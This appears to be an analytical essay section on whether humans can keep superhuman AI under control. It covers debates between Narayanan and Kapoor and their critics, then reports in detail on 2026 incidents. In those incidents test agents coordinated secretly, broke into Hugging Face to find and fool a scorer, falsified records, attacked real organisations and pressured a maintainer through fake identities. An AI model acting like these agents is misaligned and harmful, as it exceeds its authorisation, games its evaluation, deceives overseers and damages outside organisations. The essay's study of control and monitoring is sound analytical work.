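Events in 2026 support the forecast that companies would sell agents and people would want them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's connected accounts without waiting for a request each time. Meta sells a rival called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026).

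Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of how general AI would work, because practically all software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that most software already acts without asking, but people notice the programs that consult them and forget the rest. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mixture and a computer reallocates its memory without asking the owner for approval.

The evidence is less damaging to Drexler, who says today's "agentic" products mostly organise work on particular tasks. An agent that books a train ticket and stops is one of his services. An agent that watches a user's email and decides for itself when to act fits the description less well, because its task has no clear end, but the user can still disconnect the accounts it depends on. The number of people who set up accounts doesn't show how much they let the agents do, or whether they trust them with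 important decisions. Branwen's argument has held up as a prediction about what people build and buy, but the success of these products is not evidence that people have lost control of them.

### Possible tools and actual agents

The claim that superintelligence must mean loss of human control is about every superintelligence, so a single one that people kept under control would refute it. Refuting it therefore requires only that superintelligent tools be possible, which is a much weaker claim than that people will build only tools. Drexler's collection of services and Bengio's Scientist AI are both coherent descriptions of a superintelligence under human control, so the two ideas don't contradict each other. To refute the claim that every real attempt must fail, one of these designs would also have to work at a superhuman level when people run it as intended. Nobody has shown whether one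 can.

Reassurance requires far more than showing that a superhuman AI can remain a tool, because one developer's safe design doesn't restrain other developers. Suppose 20 companies can build superintelligence, and each has a 95% chance of building only tools. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 build only tools is about 36%. Competition could lower that figure, since a company that sees a rival profit from agents has a reason to build them too.

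A single dangerous agent would not necessarily defeat everyone else. Drexler expects superhuman services to exist before any such agent does, and argues that people could use these services for security. Defenders could have more computers, better intelligence and more time to plan, so the agent would lack the overwhelming advantage it has in stories where it is the only superintelligence.

Bengio and colleagues doubt that superior resources would be enough, because an attacker can choose a form of attack that is hard to defend against. An AI might secretly prepare a contagious and lethal virus. Friendly superintelligences could perhaps design a vaccine quickly, but people would still need months or years to test, manufacture and distribute it. The attacker could release further viruses in the meantime.

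Drexler's argument is stronger when defenders can find an agent before it acts, or can respond as fast as it attacks, as they might in a contest over computers. The virus example better supports Bengio and colleagues, because biology and manufacturing slow defenders down however intelligent their AI is. It shows that one agent could do enormous harm, but people would lose control in the strict sense only if they could not stop the agent afterwards.

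None of the three designs can stop people from ignoring it. Drexler expects people to build dangerous agents unless others prevent them, and Bengio and colleagues say their technical safeguards also need laws and treaties. Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power that developers may use, and to hold them strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

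## Whether institutions can keep AI under control

A safe design doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous one, so control over AI depends partly on laws, companies and the way people use it. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it depends mainly on these. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how society adopts it, and that people can stay in control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

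### People who have AI too

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI's power matters, rather than its intelligence, and that people get most of their own power from tools such as AI. They therefore think a very capable AI should be compared with a group of people who also have AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than that group. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, because intelligence has no single scale and humans can absorb other intelligences into their own.

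Scott Alexander and colleagues reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, the group known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own research within a few years. They cite a 2017 parody that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a person. Size has no single scale either, since a snake may be 40 feet long and six inches wide, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a human. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence also avoids the problem, because a system that outperforms humans at virtually every task is ahead however one weighs the tasks.

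The comparison with people who have AI is harder to answer. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the comparison is true by construction, because it credits every improvement in AI to the humans. The comparison also assumes that the AI helps them. A company whose accounting agent is secretly moving money can't count the agent's skill as its own. It would need other AI systems that it could trust, and whether people will have those is part of the dispute. Using the comparison to argue that people will stay in control therefore assumes the conclusion, as some arguments on the other side do.

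Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for tasks that need superhuman speed, such as chess and some nuclear reactor controls. In a reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part, and people control the reactor as a whole. They think that in many other areas, trained people already perform almost as well as is possible, given the role of chance. They predict that AI will never do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections.

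Recent evidence casts some doubt on that prediction. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had passed the median public forecaster, and its straight-line projection shows them matching the best human forecasters by mid-2027. A tie would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but it would leave little reason to expect progress to stop there. The essay's evidence on persuasion is weaker. It cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests. Even in one of the higher-stakes tests they discuss, people stood to lose only a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

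### Authority that an AI has to earn

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI authority in serious matters only after it has proved reliable in less serious ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the instruction literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners will switch it off and redesign it. Nobody would then put that robot in charge of a factory, let alone give it the means to turn the world's resources into paperclips.

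If a system completes n independent tasks without a failure, its owner can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, the owner would need about three million. Trust therefore takes a long time to build where mistakes are serious. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of trials could expand on the last.

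Organisations also have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little for productivity, because the gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, which would give people time to notice faults and correct them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

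The rule about failures assumes that a system behaves in serious work as it did in the trials. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass every trial. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already deceive people to some extent, but they regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's inner workings, use other AI to detect deception and put further defences outside the model. These measures help, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse once researchers suppressed its internal signals that it was being tested. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about a system that can recognise a trial, and the owner would have to rely on the other defences.

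### Means of control

Narayanan and Kapoor write that discussions of control tend to focus on two extremes. Developers can align a system and leave safety decisions to it, or have a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment is reliable enough for the first approach. The second loses most of the benefit of automation, so the person ends up approving actions without checking them, or the company loses to a less careful rival. They prefer methods between the two, many of which engineers already use for other machines and software.

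A company that uses an AI agent to pay its invoices could combine several safeguards. An auditor would check the agent's work before the agent went into service and at intervals afterwards. A monitor would watch payments as they happened and call a person when something looked wrong. If the agent malfunctioned, a fail-safe would make it fall back on a fixed rule, such as paying nothing. Limited permissions would keep it out of the payroll system. The company could also make the agent refer doubtful cases to a person, or have a simpler and more reliable AI check its decisions.

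Most of these methods don't require an overseer as intelligent as the system, and limited permissions work whatever the system's goals are, provided that it can't bypass them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to supervising machines. They admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish without human involvement, but they expect the resulting accidents to discourage this.

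### A forecast about people

Like Pinker's argument, Narayanan and Kapoor's account of earned authority supports the circularity objection to stories that begin with an all-powerful AI, because these stories skip the decisions in which people could have refused to give the AI more authority.

But people who can withhold authority may not do so. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that organisations wait for proof of reliability and that adoption takes decades. These are forecasts about human behaviour, and evidence could refute them. Narayanan and Kapoor present them that way too, describing what they see as the median outcome and giving no probabilities. Someone who cites their essay as proof that AI cannot escape control is assuming that these forecasts are correct.

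The forecast also has a stated limit. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, discusses "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself. Their case for human control is mainly about the period before superintelligence, so it can't refute a claim about what would happen afterwards.

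### How quickly people trust AI

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why cautious institutions adopt AI slowly with examples such as a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Meanwhile doctors began using ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals. In one study, 76% of doctors said they used it for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

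These figures count everyone who uses AI at all, so AI may still be used for only a small share of working hours. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. But the figures do weaken the claim that organisations act as gatekeepers, because staff started using AI on their own, without any committee having checked its record.

Alexander and colleagues also say that AI companies, governments and the armed forces matter far more than other adopters. AI companies face few of the obstacles that slow hospitals down. They know the technology, little regulation applies to their internal use of it, and they have already handed much of their research to their models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so their argument holds however fast research goes. That is plausible for effects on jobs but less plausible for loss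 of control, because an agent can do harm before anyone deploys it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during an evaluation.

Military AI is a larger gap. Narayanan and Kapoor leave it out of their analysis because much of it is secret. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that the American military already uses AI widely, and that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's best model for "all lawful purposes". If generals hand over authority to AI sooner than hospitals do, we can infer little from hospitals about the cases that matter most.

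Both sides underestimated the speed of research. In their joint statement, they expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year after the statement, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, although people had chosen the problem. This faster progress doesn't show that adoption will be just as fast, but it gives institutions less time to prepare.

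### Whether competition punishes early trust

Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to favour caution, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Self-driving cars are their main example. Waymo, which released its cars cautiously, leads the industry. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that markets did not favour caution in social media. It is harder to show that a company's recommendations made a teenager depressed than to show that its car hit someone.

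Regulators have often ended races of this kind by making companies bear the cost of accidents, as they did in mining, meatpacking and aviation. This works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trusting an AI early saves a company £10 million a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does £5 billion of damage. The damage averages £50 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a company worth £500 million would lose only £5 million a year on average, so it would profit from trusting the AI early. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a version of this problem, in which a company is so big that its failure brings others down with it, and they answer that no company should have that much power.

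*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds a motive for racing that liability wouldn't change. Many people at the leading AI companies believe that the only way to prevent a catastrophe is to reach superintelligence first, with a well-aligned model. The more they care about safety, the more reason they have to hurry. If they are wrong about a rival's intentions or about their own model, their concern for safety makes the race worse.

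Customers don't always punish failure either. The AI Futures Project describes how the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. After the company briefly took it down, millions of people went on asking it for facts. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that somebody did switch it off and that a chatbot's insults are minor. But they predicted that a system that failed in minor matters would not go on to more important ones, and Grok's developer, xAI, was among the companies that signed contracts worth $800 million with the Defense Department that summer.

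### Power that nobody granted

Organisations can withhold authority from an AI, but the AI might also take authority it wasn't given. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that an AI told to get coffee might start a coffee business as a means to that end, so that a small request leads to a long series of actions nobody asked for. This example is only a small problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because an AI like that would fail its early trials, like the paperclip robot. A system that stole access while appearing to do its job well would be a greater problem.

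They do consider an agent that escapes from an obscure company and copies itself. They answer that the main defences should be outside the AI, in well-protected infrastructure and good cybersecurity, which work against human attackers and would also work against a misaligned system. Such defences would make an AI slower to turn stolen access into more access, and would help people find and revoke that access.

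Alexander and colleagues agree that this works while AI is near human level, and value it because it buys time, but they doubt that it would work against a superintelligence. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad and everyone else. In the joke, a good password stops any attacker except Mossad, which nothing can stop. A government that expects spies uses passwords but also checks the loyalty of its staff. Alexander and colleagues see alignment as the equivalent of that loyalty check for AI.

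The comparison shows why skill and persistence can defeat ordinary precautions. But Mossad is dangerous partly because a state gives it money, staff and legal protection. A superintelligence with one stolen password would have none of these at first. If the comparison is meant to show that such a system would win, it assumes the system already has some of the power that the argument must show it could gain.

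Alexander and colleagues also argue that AI defenders might not help. If the attacking and defending systems are both misaligned, they might make a deal instead of fighting. This would defeat Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that better AI will help people catch bad AI. For this to happen, the defending systems must have goals that conflict with their task and be able to reach an agreement with the attacker, and the people and simpler programs monitoring them must fail to notice it. Developers can test for each of these conditions in existing models.

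In a joint statement published by Asterisk, contributors from AI 2027 agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that people should now treat every AI as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agree that no current AI should have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. But the AI 2027 contributors expect every method of control except alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other methods to keep helping.

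### Why the policies diverge

Both camps want developers to disclose their safety measures, allow independent audits and protect whistleblowers. They disagree about measures that make sense mainly if superintelligence would be uncontrollable, such as requiring licences to build powerful models or banning the publication of their weights. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation. They argue that it does harm if AI is a normal technology, because it leaves powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, and when thousands of services depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. They prefer resilience, preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage, for instance with early-warning systems and better defences for the software that others rely on.

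Kapoor argues in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that a government measure is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Nuclear nonproliferation was extraordinary and very costly, but governments could partly enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor argues that AI has no such bottleneck and that rival states can match the best models within months.

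Their critics fear the opposite mistake of waiting until it is too late. The AI Futures Project compares the dispute to early March 2020, when some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative in a similar sense, because research might show that the true risk is zero. Alexander and colleagues answer that people who are very unsure about a danger shouldn't act as if they were sure they were safe.

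A simple calculation shows why the critics are willing to act on a small probability. Let p be the probability that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable without drastic measures, B the benefit of those measures if it would be, and C the harm they do if it wouldn't. The measures are worth taking on average when:

p > C / (B + C)

If B is 99 times as large as C, a probability above 1% is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of reasoning. They argue that nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model from which to estimate p, and that experts' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. They also doubt that B is positive. For example, nonproliferation might increase the danger it was meant to reduce by encouraging developers to give AI systems more data and more authority over safety decisions. The doubt about B is the more serious objection. A large enough B can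 justify a measure despite great uncertainty about p, but a measure that makes things worse in both cases is unjustified whatever p is.

Whether B is positive depends on the policy measure. Alexander and colleagues say they don't want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. They have in mind rules for those companies, or a treaty under which the United States and China both slow down, and argue that this would reduce concentration of power as well as misalignment. They also question whether spreading a technology widely makes a society more resilient. A government can cut off a terrorist group's money more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

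The goal of keeping humans in control is less controversial than the means. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could support such a rule because it describes what institutions should do anyway, and Alexander and colleagues because it gives a reason to stop companies from building AI that nobody can control.

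Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue resilience for now and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently. This plan depends on early warning signs and on governments able to respond to them. Alexander and colleagues doubt that the signs would come in time, since the most dangerous advances may happen quickly inside a few companies. Kapoor writes that the American federal government has become so slow at ordinary policymaking that extraordinary measures look attractive in comparison, and that politicians who neglect resilience may be forced into them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call existing institutions an important source of stability, but say that they need serious reforms and that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their account implies that the institutions they rely on to control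 AI are not yet ready to do so.

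## What the 2026 escapes from test environments show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon found that agents in their own tests had also attacked real organisations or tried to deceive real people. Until then, the dispute over loss of control had relied mainly on thought experiments and staged tests.

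### The task and the break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test gives each agent a program with a particular flaw and asks it to exploit that flaw to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact other agents. It could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI had left off some of its products' safeguards because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

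Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that estimate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, far too much to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they warn that it made mistakes they may not have caught.

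On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages for other agents through the package service. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had found a way to work out the flags without attacking anything. They could have passed by submitting these flags, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how agents got them. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

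The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the scorer's code or records of other attempts at the test. They used several software flaws and login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and spread through the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part. METR had AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which 89 of the 100 also mentioned.

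According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### Missed warnings and recovery

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents overloaded the package service, and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders of the response understood that the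 agents were working together. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

The attack on Hugging Face ended partly by accident. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why but suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. On 19 July, an alert about other activity led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its models to the attack the next day.

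OpenAI then stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible and locked away the models' weights. They later found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI was not using some of its best safeguards during these tests. It had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't run it. The company now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests similarly capable models that can use tools. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

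### Cases at Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models reached the internet through a connection left open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, not by breaking out of the test environment. Their instructions said that they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation.

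The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

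AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise and lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of an alert and found no resulting harm, but it admits that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

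European regulators are considering whether the two companies broke the law. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission had asked both for information. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might begin that month or in January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this.

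### Alignment or security

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a split in how experts understood these events. Many AI safety researchers see a failure of alignment that will get worse, because more capable agents will do more damage and may learn to hide their reasoning. Among security specialists, a common view is that the companies neglected basic precautions.

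There is good evidence that the agents were misaligned. They often recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. OpenAI also found that searching for hidden files and probing the system's limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had reinforced this behaviour, as we would expect from Baum's analysis of rewards and imperfect monitors.

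The agents' conduct also bears on instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR had classified, 66 showed a general interest in credentials or shared computers, beyond what they needed for their task. But the agents were less attached to their survival than the theory might suggest. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs in failure, because the results would help the others. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

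It is less clear that misalignment grows with capability. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI had trained to collaborate and to be unusually persistent. This doesn't show that the model was more prone to attack, because METR doesn't say how many agents OpenAI started with each model. Still, in its own analysis, OpenAI blames persistence and collaboration, and developers can train for more or less of both. At Anthropic, the newest of the three models was the only one that stopped by itself, which Anthropic rightly calls too little evidence for a trend.

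The security specialists can point to the alert that staff set aside in June and the monitor that nobody had switched on. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But carelessness at one company isn't the whole explanation. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the models had become more capable. Precautions that had been adequate for weaker agents no longer were, and AISI says much the same about its own decision to allow internet access.

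The two explanations are compatible. A well-aligned agent would not have exploited the flaws, and a better barrier or an earlier response would have stopped a badly aligned one. Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position but lean towards security. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved research problem. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

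They also acknowledge mistakes in their 2025 essay. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, before wide deployment, and they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underrated how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how fast it could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. Their misplaced confidence in companies does the most damage to their case for human control, which depends on organisations using the safeguards they have.

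Kapoor and Narayanan argue that another of their predictions has held up. They expected dangerous behaviour to show while agents were still far from being able to do serious harm, which would give society time to respond. The agents were, in their words, "incompetent at hiding their traces", and the public reaction was fierce. OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

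But the agents may have left traces because they weren't trying to hide from people. METR found that the agents put great effort into falsifying records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained successful small tests of this. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and their written reasoning stayed open to inspection. Agents trying to deceive their supervisors might hide their actions better. Early warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff first saw signs of trouble about eight weeks before the company understood what was happening.

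### Whether the agents went rogue

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026, with Nobel Suhendra) rejects the idea that these agents turned against anyone. People who fear rogue AI imagine a machine that is intelligent enough to overcome all resistance but follows a harmless request so literally that it ruins everything. Archer and Suhendra think this is a contradiction, because they regard a person's ability to question a plan that keeps failing as part of what makes intelligence general.

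They argue that language models lack it. They call the models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions began and cannot recognise when the story has become absurd, so an agent given an impossible hacking task keeps hacking. On this view, the incident shows a limit of AI's intelligence, and the danger comes from relying on systems that cannot take responsibility for what they do.

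This describes part of the episode well, since hundreds of agents spent days on an attack that could not raise their scores. But one agent noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to join. Another stopped because the action was unauthorised, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted the word "GO". Archer and Suhendra could answer that refusing also continues a familiar kind of story. But if they count both refusing and taking part as continuing a story, it is hard to say what behaviour would be evidence against their view.

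Their argument resembles Müller and Cannon's, and Häggström's reply applies here too, since an agent can have a thought without acting on it. Many of the agents considered whether the attack was ethical and attacked anyway.

Whether the agents were rebelling or blindly extending a plot matters little for control. Hugging Face had to lock them out either way, and an agent that cannot question a bad plan needs outside restraint as much as one with hostile aims. Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems are risky.

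### Whether control had already been lost

Read as a claim about causes, the circularity objection is that people lose control of an AI only if they hand that control over. The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence against this. OpenAI had not chosen to let these agents use the internet or talk to one another. The agents started with permission to install software and gained the rest in steps, using what they gained at each step to take the next. Hugging Face's staff had made no decision about the agents, yet they lost control of some of their servers for about two days. The incident is not evidence against the other reading of the objection, which is true by definition.

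The other cases are weaker evidence. Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open by mistake, so they did not have to defeat the barrier around the test. AISI deliberately gave its agents access. It had not permitted them to deceive anyone, but it relied on them to respect that limit.

OpenAI weakened its ability to intervene when it left its monitor off, because people can't stop misbehavior they don't know about. A critic could say that this, along with running the models with fewer safeguards, meant OpenAI had already given up control. But its staff could still have stopped the run they investigated in June, and deciding not to was a mistake in how they used that control. In July they stopped the tests soon after they understood the problem.

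The agents also relied on software flaws that nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face knew about. If every unknown flaw counted as control given up, the objection would again be true by definition.

A more modest claim is that companies can control agents like these if they use the safeguards they already have. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face gives this some support. However, OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. The claim can be tested on new cases, but it is a forecast about safeguards, which is different from the charge that the argument for loss of control is circular.

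The incident also does not support the claim that superintelligence must mean loss of control, because the agents were far from superintelligent and people regained control. The agents misunderstood their own test and got in one another's way, and some crashed their own virtual computers while experimenting.

### Why the rates remain unknown

The gain-and-removal model compares how fast unauthorised access produces more access with how fast people can revoke it. At Hugging Face, access grew faster than people revoked it for a short time. The agents went from running commands in one small part of the system to high-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The incident doesn't provide the information needed to calculate a growth rate and apply it to stronger AI.

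The growth rate depends on what is counted. If the agents' access grew from one server to 41 over two days, it doubled about every nine hours. But a single administrator's password may be more useful than 40 servers, and counting passwords or groups of machines would give a different rate. The number of agents also rose partly because OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. It then fell when many of them stopped for unknown reasons, so nobody can tell how long the growth would have continued.

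The time people took to respond also varied widely between the cases.

| Where agents acted without permission | When it began | When people stopped or discovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 13 July | 2 days |
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's rebuilt package service | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Anthropic's earliest case | April | 24 July | About 3 months |

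These delays seem to have depended more on who was watching, and for what, than on how capable the agents were. In Anthropic's cases, the two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing. Finding the agents is also only the first step in removing them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package service.

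The frequency of such behaviour is just as uncertain. Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in about one run in 12, but the two organisations ran different exercises under different conditions. The known cases also exclude any that went unnoticed. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log them systematically. Such records would let researchers compare similar agents under similar safeguards.

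Even good figures for today's agents might not hold for stronger ones. Greater capability might not have made this attack worse. A more capable group could have broken into Hugging Face more quickly, but it could also have realised that the scorer didn't check how the agents got the flags, submitted the flags on the first day and left Hugging Face alone.
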